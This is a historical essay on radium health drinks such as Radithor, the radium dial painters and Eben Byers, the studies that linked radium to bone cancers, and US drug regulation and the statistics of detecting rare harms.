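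The Council was wrong to require a minimum dose of radium before anyone had shown that radium worked or found a dose that was safe over many years. A minimum makes sense for a drug that works, such as quinine, because selling a dose too weak to stop malaria would be fraudulent and dangerous. Sterns's range for radon water was 2 to 20 microcuries a day "or more", so doctors had a minimum but no firm upper limit. The rule probably did less harm with radon devices than with radium solutions, because most of the radon soon left the body. Someone who drank the minimum accepted dose of radium every day for a year would have swallowed 730 micrograms.

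### Jars, creams and fakes

The best-known home device, the Revigator, was too weak to qualify. It was a jar made partly from radium ore, and the instructions were to fill it every night and drink six or more glasses a day. Frame writes that the company sold several hundred thousand, and that each cost $29.50 in 1929. Families who couldn't afford one or wanted something portable could buy a radioactive cone to drop into ordinary water.

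Other companies sold radium soap, toothpaste, suppositories and chocolate. As early as 1918, American shops carried face creams and hair tonic from the English firm Radior, with a guarantee that they would stay radioactive for at least twenty years. The French Tho-Radia creams, which contained small amounts of thorium and radium, followed in the early 1930s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Radium Historical Items Catalog* lists a "Dr. Howell" who put his name to harmless radium remedies for piles and enlarged prostates and to a radium cure for deafness.

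Many products contained no radium and so could not cause radium poisoning. Daugherty describes Radol, a supposed cancer cure whose inventor called himself a professor at a college that did not exist. The journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams wrote that Radol contained as much radium as dishwater. The seller of the Ray-Cura, a quilted pad, promised that its radium ore would cure cancer, epilepsy and tuberculosis. Federal officials stopped its distribution in 1929 after finding that he had filled it with ordinary soil.

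Even a cheap tonic could contain real radium, although radium sold for at least $120,000 a gram during the 1910s. At that price, a microgram cost only twelve cents, so a company could put that much in a one-dollar bottle and still make a good profit.

### William Bailey and Radithor

William Bailey sold the radium tonic Radithor from East Orange, New Jersey, from about 1925 to 1930. Each half-ounce bottle contained distilled water with at least one microcurie each of radium-226 and radium-228. ORAU's *Radithor (ca. 1928)* reports that he sold more than 400,000 bottles at a dollar each. Together, the bottles would have needed only about 0.4 grams of radium-226.

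Bailey had left Harvard after three semesters but claimed to have graduated and to hold a doctorate from Vienna. In 1915 the authorities arrested him over a company that took about 1,500 orders for cheap cars, although its factory was an abandoned sawmill with one box of tools. He served thirty days in prison. In 1918 he paid a fine for false claims about an impotence remedy called Las-I-Go for Superb Manhood. By 1922 he was selling radium tablets, and he later offered a gold-cased radium device for men to wear under the scrotum at night.

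Bailey promised $1,000 to anyone who could prove that a bottle of Radithor contained less radium than the label stated, and no one ever did. He also guaranteed, falsely, that it was harmless in every respect. The $1,000 offer was clever advertising because many competing products were fakes. A customer who had learned to distrust them could see that Bailey was telling the truth about the contents and might then believe him about the safety.

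Popular Science's *The radioactive ‘miracle water’ that killed its believers* quotes a 1929 pamphlet in which Radithor's maker called it the greatest therapeutic force known to mankind. He claimed it could treat more than 150 conditions, including heart disease, leukaemia, impotence, flatulence and wrinkles. Eben Byers, a wealthy steel manufacturer, began drinking it on a physician's advice and died of radium poisoning in 1932.

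Bailey made wilder claims than most doctors, but his doses were no more extreme. Someone who drank a bottle of Radithor a day for twelve weeks would have taken 84 micrograms of radium-226, very close to the 81 micrograms in Field's course for high blood pressure. They would also have taken a similar activity of radium-228. The AMA-accepted Standard Radium Solution contained twice as much radium-226 per bottle as Radithor's guaranteed minimum. In 1923 Bailey made an agreement with Field and with John Brinkley, who was famous for implanting goats' glands in men, to combine their two treatments.

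### Who made radium ordinary

In "The Radium Industry in the United States," the first chapter of *Seduced by Radium* (2022), Maria Rentetzi argues that companies did the most to turn radium from a scientific object into a product. She focuses on the Standard Chemical Company of Pittsburgh, whose subsidiary made Standard Radium Solution. Joseph Flannery, who founded Standard Chemical, entered the business after looking for radium in Europe to treat his sister's cancer. He began mining in 1911, when there was almost no American market for radium. Each gram took about 500 tons of ore, so the company had to spend heavily before it could sell anything.

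Cancer treatment became its main medical market, but the company also promoted radium as a drink. At an open house in 1913, visitors tasted radium water from glass coolers on Flannery's desk. A company physician, William Cameron, ran a free radium clinic in Pittsburgh and helped edit a journal called *Radium*, which published articles on topics such as injections for high blood pressure. Field, whose results other doctors read in medical journals, was also a sales representative for Standard Chemical. This gave him a strong financial reason not to look for evidence against his figures, though it doesn't prove that he invented them.

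Some doctors saw the danger of leaving radium to the market. In January 1914 Congress held hearings on a bill to put radium-bearing public land under federal control. The surgeon Robert Abbe warned that manufacturers would otherwise sell radium to doctors across the country who knew nothing about it and wanted a little "as a toy". But he and his allies mainly wanted to keep enough radium for cancer patients. Flannery and other mine owners fought the bill, and it failed.

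All five Standard Chemical employees who regularly handled radium tubes, including the research director, Charles Viol, already had burns on their thumbs and fingers. The company introduced forceps in 1914 but did not add lead shields to protect the body until about seven years later. The burns did little to discredit radium drinks, because anyone who believed in mild radium therapy already expected large doses to destroy tissue. Women who painted watch dials with radium also swallowed small amounts of it when they used their lips to shape their brushes to a point.

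Rentetzi's argument explains much that a history of quacks would miss, especially how radium drinks won the support of doctors and the AMA. But the industry did not create the demand by itself. Burch's *Get Me a Radium Highball* traces radium "health" water in New York back to 1904, seven years before Flannery founded his company. In the same period, advertisers in other cities were already promising that radium would cure every disease. Bud points out in a largely favourable review, *Maria Rentetzi, Seduced by Radium*, that Rentetzi does not compare radium with the vitamin craze of the same years, which might have shown how much of the enthusiasm was specific to radium.

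Most early sellers used the name radium but had no radium to sell. Standard Chemical could supply actual radium in measured doses, with directions for doctors. Arthur Miller, one of its chemists, said decades later that he shuddered to think of the gallons of radium drinking water the company had made, and shuddered even more at the solutions it had sold for injection.

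## How radium was shown to kill, 1924 to the 1990s

Frederick Proescher, who directed research at Standard Chemical, injected radium into 34 people. He reported in 1913 and 1914 that patients tolerated doses of up to 1,000 microcuries well. Rowland (1994), in a history of the American radium studies, estimates that a woman injected with 1,000 microcuries has a 30 to 50 per cent chance of developing cancer of the bone or head. The cancer can take from five to more than fifty years to appear, so Proescher may have described his patients accurately but written too early to see any cancers that developed.

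### Radium in the bones

Radium is chemically similar to calcium, so the body builds some of it into bone. In the 1960s a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave elderly volunteers imitation watch-dial paint containing radioactive tracers. The volunteers absorbed about 20 per cent of the radium they swallowed.

Most of the absorbed radium soon leaves, and the rest leaves very slowly. W. P. Norris and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, worked out the rate from hospital patients with written records of their radium injections. Their formula was

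R = 0.54 × t^(−0.52)

where R is the fraction of the absorbed radium still in the body after t days. Suppose someone swallows 100 micrograms and absorbs 20. By this formula about 1.8 micrograms remain after a month, 0.5 after a year and 0.1 after twenty-five years. Even that last tenth of a microgram gives off about 3,700 alpha particles a second. Argonne later found that people with small amounts lost radium faster than the formula predicts, so it probably overstates what a light user would retain.

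Alpha particles from radium in bone do nearly all their damage close to the deposit. Argonne researchers examined thin slices of bone from heavily exposed people and found that mineral had blocked as many as a quarter of the fine canals that carry blood vessels. Bone without a blood supply dies and breaks easily. The jaw is especially vulnerable because bacteria can reach it through the teeth. Radium also turns into radon, which collects in the sinuses and in the air spaces behind the ears and irradiates their linings.

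Animal tests might have missed the danger. In 1944 Robley Evans, the physicist who led the MIT work, and his colleagues reported that rats needed about 150 times as much radium per unit of body weight as people did to develop the same chronic symptoms.

### The watch-dial painters

The U.S. Radium Corporation, originally the Radium Luminous Materials Corporation, ran a watch-dial studio in Orange, New Jersey. *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* records that it employed as many as 250 young women at its busiest, some only fifteen. They used a glowing paint made with radium and zinc sulphide and drew their brushes between their lips to keep a fine point.

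Frederick Flinn, a professor of industrial hygiene at Columbia University, estimated how much paint the dial painters swallowed. He collected a week's worth of cloths from a factory where painters used them to point their brushes, and calculated that a woman who used her lips instead could swallow half a gram of paint a day. Estimates of the radium in that much paint range from 2.5 to about 17 microcuries. The low figure falls within the two to six micrograms a day that the maker of Standard Radium Solution recommended. The painters' health was therefore good, though unplanned, evidence about radium drinks.

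Grace Fryer painted dials in Orange from 1917 to 1920 and then left for another job. In 1924 she visited a dentist, Theodor Blum, with severe dental trouble and a wasting jaw. Blum suspected the paint and named the condition "radium jaw". Other painters soon appeared with the same symptoms.

There were several other possible causes. Phosphorus was an obvious one because it had destroyed match workers' jaws. The company thought dirty brushes might be to blame and had them sterilised. In a June 1928 letter to New York City's health commissioner, the company's president also suggested that it had hired, out of kindness, "cripples" and people unfit for other work, and that the public now blamed radium for their ailments.

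Poor health when hired would not explain why so many former employees developed the same unusual jaw disease, though some probably did have unrelated illnesses. In 1925 Frederick Hoffman, an insurance statistician, described seventeen people with stubborn jaw infections and marked anaemia, five of whom had died.

The company had already hired Cecil and Katherine Drinker and W. B. Castle, all of Harvard, to investigate the factory, with particular attention to zinc. By the company president's own account, Cecil Drinker reported on 3 June 1924 that he could find no direct cause and that "radium looked suspicious". The team did not publish its findings until 1925 because the company, citing lawsuits, asked it to wait. In the meantime the company turned to Flinn, who concluded in 1926 that dial painting was not hazardous, though he noted that five Orange painters had died of a cause he could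 not determine.

The delay kept this evidence from painters elsewhere who were still swallowing radium. In 1925 an officer of the Radium Dial Company, which had employed about 1,000 young women in Illinois, told a federal investigator that it was practically impossible to stop them from putting the brushes in their mouths.

### Martland's measurements and autopsies

Harrison Martland, the medical examiner of Essex County, New Jersey, looked for radium in the painters' bodies. *Some unrecognized dangers in the use and handling of radioactive substances* (Martland, Conlon and Knef, 1925) described in detail three painters, all of whom were radioactive. One had died of anaemia and infection, another was ill with a decaying jaw, and the third was healthy.

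Martland detected gamma rays from living dial painters, and neither phosphorus nor zinc could have produced them. He also found radon in their breath. Radon decays so quickly that a woman who had left the factory months earlier could not still be exhaling what she had breathed in there, so it had to come from radium inside her. At autopsy he laid pieces of bone against dental X-ray film, and the radiation left an image. *Archival records housed at USTUR support radium dial worker dosimetry* describes records that include one such test, in which a painter's jaw and liver gave the strongest radiation of the ashed tissues.

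The healthy woman's case was harder to interpret, because a single examination could not show whether she had escaped harm from radium or had yet to suffer it.

Martland was also wrong on some points. He thought radium settled mainly in the spleen, marrow and liver, as well as in bone. Flinn replied at a meeting in October 1925 that he found it chiefly in the hard part of the bone, which was closer to the truth.

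Another objection was that something peculiar to the Orange plant had made the women ill. Swen Kjaer, the federal investigator, pointed out that Orange was the only known dial studio that shared a building with a radium laboratory, so gamma rays from the laboratory might have caused the anaemia. Flinn himself found strong evidence against this as a general explanation. In 1927 he described a painter at a clock factory in Waterbury, Connecticut, who had tripped and broken her thigh bone without falling. Her bones were decaying and her body contained about 100 microcuries of radium. She died that year, and in 1928 Flinn conceded that radioactive material was "at the bottom of the trouble".

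Kjaer may still have been right about some of the deaths. In 1969 researchers exhumed a worker who had died in 1922 and whom Martland had listed as a radium victim. They found only 0.006 microcuries, too little to explain a fatal anaemia.

In 1929 Martland and a colleague reported two cases of bone sarcoma, a rare cancer, among fifteen people whose deaths they attributed to radium. Two years later he counted five among eighteen. These people were not a random sample, since Martland had already decided that radium had killed them. But later researchers put the natural risk at about six cases in 10,000 people, so even a workforce of 1,000 would be expected to have less than one case, and five were very unlikely to be due to chance.

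In 1929 the US Department of Labor published a survey of 31 plants. Its investigators had found 42 people with radiation poisoning, 23 of them dead. Thirty-three of the 42 were dial painters, all of whom had pointed their brushes with their lips. This proved little by itself, because nearly every dial painter of that period had done so.

Factories stopped lip-pointing in about 1925, but women continued to paint dials with radium. A later study followed these workers to the end of 1989. Of the 1,301 women who entered the industry before 1930, 85 had died of cancers caused by radium. None of the 1,242 who started between 1930 and 1949 had. The later group had less time to develop cancer, but at least forty years is long enough for most of these tumours to appear. These women still worked near radium paint, so the difference strongly suggests that swallowing it caused the cancers.

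The slow onset of the disease also gave the company a legal advantage, because a painter could miss the deadline for suing before she knew she was ill. The company settled with five women who had sued, but its president wrote that it had "a perfect defense", partly because that deadline had passed.

### Eben Byers and Radithor

Eben Byers, a Pittsburgh iron manufacturer and the US amateur golf champion of 1906, hurt his arm in 1927 when he fell out of an upper berth on a train back from a Yale–Harvard football game. Time's *Radium Drinks*, published soon after his death, reports that Charles Clinton Moyar, a Pittsburgh physician and physiotherapist, prescribed Radithor. The pain eased and Byers felt invigorated. An injured arm often gets better on its own, but Byers credited Radithor. He sent cases of it to friends and gave some to his horses.

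ORAU says he began in December 1927 and averaged three bottles a day for two years. He stopped in 1930, when his teeth were falling out. That autumn he had jaw pain and severe headaches. Joseph Steiner, a New York X-ray specialist who had seen several of the dial painters, recognised the symptoms. HistoryNet credits the diagnosis to Flinn, who had examined Grace Fryer for U.S. Radium in 1925. Both may be right, since Steiner could have suspected radium poisoning and Flinn confirmed it.

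Robert Winn, a lawyer for the Federal Trade Commission, visited Byers at his Long Island mansion in September 1931. Surgeons had removed most of Byers's lower jaw and all of his upper jaw except two front teeth. Holes were forming in his skull and he could hardly speak, though Winn found him mentally alert. Byers died on 31 March 1932, aged 51. His friend Mary Hill, also of Pittsburgh, had died of radium poisoning the previous autumn.

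Moyar denied that Radithor had harmed Byers and blamed "a combination of blood diseases which had induced gout". He said that none of his patients had ever died from radium treatment, and that he had taken as much as Byers or more and was healthy at 51. He also said that he had never had more than a dozen patients on radium water at once, so he had few people to judge by.

Findley John, a Midwestern doctor, gave radium to hundreds of patients and took large amounts himself. Argonne estimated that he had absorbed 711 microcuries, yet he was still alive at 82. His good health was weak evidence that the treatment was safe. Of the 29 patients Argonne traced, five had developed bone sarcomas and a sixth had cancer in the air cells behind the ear. The researchers found some of the 29 because they were ill, so six in 29 overstates the risk.

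According to Rowland's summary, Gettler and Norris's 1933 autopsy paper attributed Byers's death to decay of the jaw, a brain abscess, anaemia and a final pneumonia, and did not mention cancer. Some later accounts nevertheless say that he died of cancer of the jaw. Moyar was right that Byers had a blood disease, but radium could have caused the anaemia too.

### How much radium Byers swallowed

Gettler and Norris put his consumption at about 1,400 bottles. Daugherty cites a similar range, 1,000 to 1,500, from the physician Roger Macklis, who researched the case decades later. At half an ounce each, 1,400 bottles held 700 ounces, but Popular Science gives a total of 2,800 ounces or more. The error probably comes from the article in Time, which described the bottles as holding two ounces. At that size, 1,400 bottles would hold 2,800 ounces. At the true size, 2,800 ounces would be 5,600 bottles,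 or about five a day for three years.

If the count of bottles is right and each met Bailey's guaranteed minimum strength, Byers swallowed at least 1,400 microcuries each of radium-226 and radium-228, or 2,800 in all.

The real total was probably higher. Researchers exhumed him in 1965 and calculated that 349 microcuries of radium-226 and 600 of radium-228 had entered his blood. If he absorbed 20 per cent of what he drank, he would have swallowed about 4,700 microcuries of the two combined. Rowland suggests that he drank somewhat more than 1,400 bottles. That is possible, since three a day for two years would make about 2,190. Some bottles may also have been stronger than guaranteed. The figure for radium-228 is less certain, because half of it decays in under six years and very little remained by 1965.

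Estimates of how much radium was in his body when he died differ more widely. Flinn calculated 36 micrograms, Gettler and Norris reported 74 microcuries, and the 1965 measurement found 6.1. Almost all the radium-228 had decayed by 1965, which may explain part of the gap, but the radium-226 would have lost only about one per cent of its activity. The 1965 figure is more reliable because methods of measuring radium had improved greatly.

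In 1941 an American committee that included Martland, Flinn and Evans set a limit of 0.1 microcuries for the radium in a person's body. Of the 27 people it had measurements for, seven had 0.5 microcuries or less and no symptoms, while the other twenty had between 1.2 and 23 and were all ill. The limit was one-fifth of the highest amount the committee had seen without symptoms. According to the 1965 measurement, Byers had 61 times the limit in his body. Researchers exhumed William Bailey, who sold him the drink, in 1970 and found 11 times the limit. Bailey had died of bladder cancer at 64, but the studies of radium do not establish that it causes that disease.

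### The case against Bailey

The Federal Trade Commission issued a complaint against Bailey on 5 February 1930, before doctors recognised Byers's illness. The commission's job was to stop unfair competition, so it challenged Bailey's advertising. Bailey had argued that radium's gamma rays were destructive because they penetrated deeply, and that the less penetrating alpha rays were harmless. The commission answered that alpha rays were poisonous when someone swallowed radium.

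The complaint also accused Bailey of writing books that appeared under other people's names, and of publishing doctors' reports about other radioactive waters as if they were about Radithor. His booklet's list of treatable conditions included anaemia, "necrosis", "dental conditions" and "malignancies", so a customer whom Radithor had poisoned could find a reason there to drink more of it.

According to the complaint, Bailey bought his concentrated radium from the U.S. Radium Corporation, the dial painters' employer, and only diluted it with distilled water. ORAU, following Macklis, names a different New Jersey supplier.

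Bailey contested the charges at first, but on 29 September 1931, the same month Winn interviewed Byers, he asked to withdraw his defence. The commission issued its order on 19 December, more than 22 months after the complaint. It barred him from claiming that Radithor treated any of the listed conditions or was harmless, and from calling his business a laboratory, but not from selling the drink.

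Bailey had apparently stopped selling Radithor by then. He later blamed the Depression for the failure of his radium businesses. In the early 1930s he ran three more companies that sold radioactive products, none of which the order named.

The Food and Drug Administration had even less power over him. Papers Past's *Radium Water*, a newspaper report of April 1932, says that federal food and drug officials warned the public after Byers died. According to the FDA's history, the 1906 drug law gave it no authority over advertising or medical devices. In 1933 its staff assembled a travelling exhibition of about 100 dangerous, deceptive or worthless products that they could not remove from the market. Radithor's label was truthful about the radium, and Congress did not require sellers to show that a new drug was safe until 1938.

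After Byers's death, New York's mayor, James Walker, told reporters that he would not stop drinking water from a device that added radon to it. He was probably at much less risk than Byers, since he was taking radon rather than radium.

### Counting the cancers

Evans began measuring radium in living people in the 1930s, and his records later passed to Argonne. Researchers there searched employment lists, city directories and old staff photographs for former dial painters. They also exhumed more than 100 bodies. Rundo, Keane and colleagues listed 5,784 people the project had identified by name, including 399 who had taken radium as a treatment.

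By 1990 the files covered 6,675 people, and the researchers had measured the radium in 2,383 of them. Rowland's review reports on the two kinds of cancer that the studies firmly attribute to radium. Five people had both kinds.

| | Bone sarcoma | Cancer of the sinuses or the air cells behind the ear |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among all 6,675 people | 85 | 37 |
| Cases among the 2,383 people measured | 64 | 32 |
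| Shortest time from first exposure to diagnosis | 5 years | 19 years |
| Longest time from first exposure to diagnosis | 63 years | 59 years |
| Lowest absorbed dose with a reliable estimate | 100 microcuries | 78 microcuries |

In the bone sarcoma dose, each microcurie of radium-228 counts as 2.5, because radium-228 causes more of these tumours. ATSDR, the US agency for toxic substances, gives the same ratio. The table leaves out the dose of one boy whose father, a doctor, had the family drink a glass of radium water every day as a tonic. The boy drank it for about two years from the age of six, and developed a head cancer in 1981, some fifty years later. His calculated dose was only about 26 microcuries, but the true figure was higher because growing bones shed radium quickly.

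These doses help explain why so many doctors thought radium was safe. Assuming that patients absorbed all of the radium injected and a fifth of the radium they drank, a patient on C. Everett Field's twelve-week course would have absorbed roughly 36 microcuries, less than any reliable dose in the table. Field himself lived to 81. But a patient who drank the AMA Council's minimum dose every day for a year would have absorbed about 146 microcuries, more than the lowest dose that preceded a bone sarcoma.

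Risk also rose with the square or cube of the dose absorbed, so doubling the dose would multiply the risk by four or eight. The rise levelled off at very high doses. None of the 2,101 people with the smallest doses developed a bone sarcoma.

Evans argued that there was a practical threshold because tumours took longer to appear at lower doses, so after a small enough dose a person would die of something else first. Among the people who developed bone sarcomas, the one with the lowest dose had the longest delay, 63 years from her first exposure. But Rowland finds that the bone sarcomas as a whole do not support the idea. Finding no bone sarcomas among those 2,101 people also does not rule out a small risk. If radium had given one in 1,000 of them a bone sarcoma, there would still have been about a 12 per cent chance of finding none.

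Some of the studies also overstated the risk at high doses, because researchers are more likely to hear about a person with cancer than about a healthy one. Evans had data on 102 people whose skeletons had absorbed more than 1,000 centigrays of radiation. He judged 67 of them suitable for calculating risk, and 19 of these, or 28 per cent, had tumours. Of the 35 he excluded, 24 had tumours, and including them would have raised the rate to 42 per cent.

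Two groups of patients show how hard it was to learn radium's effects from medical records. Between 1931 and 1933, when the dial painters' deaths were already well known, doctors at Elgin State Hospital in Illinois injected radium into 41 psychiatric patients. The average recorded dose was 189 microcuries, and eight of these cancers later appeared in the group. Another Midwestern clinic treated 116 people in the 1920s with an average of 43 microcuries, and researchers found none of these cancers among them. The lower dose may explain the difference, but so may earlier deaths. The clinic's patients were older and already sick, and they lived for an average of 16 years after treatment, compared with 31 at Elgin, so many of them may have died before a cancer could appear.

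The evidence for other diseases is weaker. A study of 2,696 female dial workers found nine cases of leukaemia, when about eight were expected. Among 1,261 dial painters, 26 died of breast cancer, when 16 were expected. But for reasons nobody has established, breast cancer was also more common than expected among women who started after 1930 and absorbed little radium, and unusually rare in Waterbury.

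Rowland concludes that most people who took in radium lived as long as their neighbours and seemed just as healthy. In the study of women who started as painters before 1930, 724 died of causes other than the radium cancers, compared with 755 expected. This is good evidence that moderate amounts usually did little harm, but weaker evidence about large amounts, because some of the most heavily exposed painters died too soon to enter the studies. The government ended the programme in 1993, while more than 1,000 of the people it had measured were still alive.

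### Radium-224 in Germany

German doctors went on injecting a different form of radium, radium-224, after the Second World War. Half of it decays in less than four days. *Administration of lower doses of radium-224 to ankylosing spondylitis patients* records that two patients had died of acute radiation sickness in 1912, which stopped the treatment in Germany for a time. Around 1940 a new drug, Peteosthor, combined radium-224 with platinum and a red dye to treat tuberculosis of the bone. According to *Treating infections with ionizing radiation*, the radium was supposed to collect in the infected bone and destroy the infection. Most of the patients were children and adolescents.

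Around 1950 a doctor named Spiess began to question whether the drug worked. Researchers later followed 899 people who had received such injections, mainly between 1945 and 1955. Nekolla and Walsh, in *Obituary*, a memorial to the radiation scientist Albrecht Kellerer, report 57 malignant bone tumours in this group, compared with an expected number below one. New tumours peaked about eight years after exposure. Nekolla and Walsh call the treatment completely ineffective.

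Only about a thousandth of a dose of radium-224 is left after five weeks, so the tumours came years after the radiation had ended. The long delay in the dial painters therefore cannot be due only to radium remaining in their bones. Kellerer's team also found that, for the same total dose, patients treated over a longer period had a higher risk of bone tumours. If radium-226 acts in the same way, spreading a tonic over many months would not have made it safer.

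German doctors also used smaller doses for ankylosing spondylitis, a painful inflammation of the spine. Lassmann and Eberlein (2023), in *Comparing absorbed doses and radiation risk of the α-emitting bone-seekers*, describe a study of 1,471 of these patients, who typically had ten weekly injections. Unlike the American studies of radium tonics, it had a control group: 1,324 patients with the same disease who received neither radioactive drugs nor X-rays. After about 25 years, the treated group had 21 cases of leukaemia, compared with 6.8 expected from rates in the general population, and the control group had 12, compared with 7.5 expected. Without the controls, researchers might have blamed radium for the whole excess, though the disease or its other treatments may have caused some of it.

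A later analysis of the same patients found no overall increase in deaths, perhaps because less pain and better movement protected them from other illnesses. German regulators approved the treatment again in 2000. *The Curies' element* says the treatment ended in 2005 because patients had developed leukaemia and other tumours.

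## Drug law since 1906 and what a test can detect

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, American law in the 1920s required little more of William Bailey than an accurate label for Radithor. According to FDA's *Part I*, a history of the act, the law regulated labels and did not require approval of a drug before sale. Sellers had to declare eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine, but not mercury or radium. Drugs named in the United States Pharmacopoeia, the official book of standards, had to meet its requirements for strength and purity unless the label stated how they differed.

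Under this law a druggist could still sell pure calomel, but not calomel contaminated with corrosive sublimate, like the batch that killed the French patient in the 1840s. Radithor was also legal. FDA's *80 Years of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) describes it as extremely dangerous but accurately labelled as "radioactive water". Bailey would have been in more trouble if he had left out the radium, because the label would then have been false.

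In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1906 act did not cover false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress outlawed such claims the next year, but the government had to prove that the seller meant to swindle people. Janssen (1981), in *The Story of the Laws Behind the Labels*, writes that a defendant could escape by showing that he believed in his own remedy. The maker of Banbar sold it for diabetes as an alternative to insulin, the only drug that worked. The government showed in court that Banbar had no effect and disproved the maker's evidence, but lost because it could not prove intent to swindle.

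Calomel and radium tonics could still be sold under the 1912 law. It was no threat to the many doctors who sincerely believed in calomel, and Bailey might have escaped it as well, since the radium later found in his bones suggests that he used his own products. Sellers could also move a false claim from the label to an advertisement, which the act did not cover.

### The sulfanilamide elixir and the 1938 act

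Sulfanilamide was effective against streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely for some time as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that southern customers wanted it as a liquid. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and Massengill sent out 633 shipments.

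Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the deaths at 71 adults and 34 children. According to Ballentine, a few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was lethal, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage kidneys. The law did not require Massengill to test the product or check the journals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that they contained alcohol. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", it would have broken no law.

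FDA inspectors recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons, and found that reports from doctors and druggists could be unreliable. A South Carolina doctor said that he had given the elixir to five people and that none had died. An inspector who asked around town learned that four of the doctor's patients were dead. A Georgia druggist reported selling six ounces to one customer, who was well. That was true, but he had also sold some to two other people, and both had died.

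Even so, people noticed this poison quickly, whereas radium's cancers took years to appear. The first shipments went out in early September, and by 11 October doctors in Tulsa had connected several deaths with the drug. Victims were ill for one to three weeks, and many were children with sore throats, who would not normally have died.

Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, used the disaster to argue for a stronger law, and mentioned poisoning from "radium preparations" among his other examples. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to give evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. It also banned drugs that were dangerous when used as directed, and the government no longer had to prove fraud.

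Radithor could not legally have stayed on sale after 1938, because the deaths of Eben Byers and the dial painters had already shown that radium could kill. It is less clear whether the law would have kept Radithor off the market if Bailey had invented it that year and nobody had known of those deaths. He could have submitted a few months of reports from patients who felt better, much like C. Everett Field's. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal to license AI models that also reviews drug law, notes that the FDA had only 60 days to refuse a drug. The decision might have depended on whether an official thought to ask how long radium stays in the body.

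Calomel was an old drug, so nobody had to prove that it was safe. The FDA could have tried to prove that it was dangerous, but calomel stayed on sale, and a decade later doctors in Ohio were still treating children it had poisoned.

### Proof that a drug works

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused deformities in thousands of babies in Europe whose mothers took it while pregnant. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had used the 1938 act to refuse to approve it in the United States. *Certified Safe* counts 17 affected births there.

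In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was effective as well as safe before selling it, and to report adverse reactions to the FDA afterwards. Requiring proof of effectiveness also protects patients from harm, because a drug that does nothing has no benefit to justify even a small risk. Under this law, a new drug like Radithor would have needed evidence for each disease on its label, and Bailey claimed Radithor treated more than 150.

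In 1972, the FDA began reviewing some 300,000 nonprescription products already on the market. On 7 November 1990, it banned 223 ingredients, including calomel as a laxative and as a treatment for boils (FDA, *Clean-Up of Ineffective Ingredients in OTC Drug Products*, 1990). The banned laxatives also included jalap, which Benjamin Rush had combined with calomel in his yellow fever powder.

The ban took effect six months later, almost 85 years after the 1906 act. The FDA could ban calomel without showing that it had poisoned anyone, because manufacturers had sent no proof that it worked despite many chances to do so. A later rule, FDA's *Status of Certain Additional Over-the-Counter Drug Category II and III Active Ingredients* (1998), removed calomel from first-aid antiseptics. By then the agency knew of twenty mercury products that the rule would affect, none of which contained calomel.

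### Supplements after 1994

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 set a much weaker standard for vitamins, minerals, herbs and similar products that people swallow. A company needs no approval to sell one. If an ingredient was not on the market before October 1994, the company must usually notify the FDA 75 days ahead and explain why it expects the ingredient to be safe. The FDA has to show that a supplement poses an unreasonable risk to remove it from sale as unsafe.

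A supplement's label may not claim to treat a disease, but it may say that the product supports some part or function of the body. Bailey would have had to drop his list of diseases, though he might have kept a vaguer promise of vigour. The FDA would certainly act against a supplement that it knew contained radium or calomel, but it would have difficulty with a slow poison that nobody had yet recognised, as radium was when people began to drink it. Even a product that does harm quickly can stay on sale for years under this law. The FDA banned ephedra, a stimulant herb sold for weight loss, only in 2004, after many reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths.

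### How many people a test needs

A legal duty to test a drug protects people only if the test can detect the harm. Suppose a remedy seriously harms 1 user in 500, the rough estimate for pink disease among children exposed to mercury. If a company tests it on 100 people, the chance that none of them is seriously harmed is (499/500)^100, or about 82 per cent. The company would probably see no such harm and could truthfully say so.

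If a drug harms a fraction p of the people who take it, the chance of seeing no case of harm in a test on n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, a test must be large enough to bring this down to 0.05, which takes about 3/p people. For a harm that affects 1 person in 500, that is about 1,500 people.

| True rate of harm | Chance that 100 people show no case | Chance that 1,500 people show no case | People needed for a 95% chance of seeing a case |
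|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 13% | under 0.1% | about 150 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | under 0.1% | about 300 |
| 1 in 500 | 82% | 5% | about 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 22% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 86% | about 30,000 |

The same sum also works backwards, so if none of n people is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. After 300 people without a case, the true rate may be as high as 1 per cent, but it may also be zero, since the rule gives an upper limit and not an estimate.

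Charles Clinton Moyar, who prescribed Radithor for Byers, said that no patient of his had ever died from radium, and that he had never had more than a dozen on it at once. The rule of three is too rough for so small a group, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 22 per cent on the death rate for twelve patients with no deaths. Even if he had been right about Byers, such a record could not have ruled out a death rate of one in five.

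These figures assume that the researchers recognise every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical trials, advises that when a study reports no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly its researchers looked for it. Only 21 per cent of the children with mercury poisoning in Ohio had salivation and inflamed gums. A researcher who looked only for these signs would therefore have needed about 7,000 children instead of 1,500.

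It is also much easier to see a case than to prove what caused it. If an illness already strikes 1 person in 500 and a drug doubles the rate, one or two cases among the drug's users do not show that the drug caused them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a trial would need nearly 12,000 people on the drug and as many in a control group. Bone sarcoma and decay of the jaw were easier to connect with radium because both were very rare in other people.

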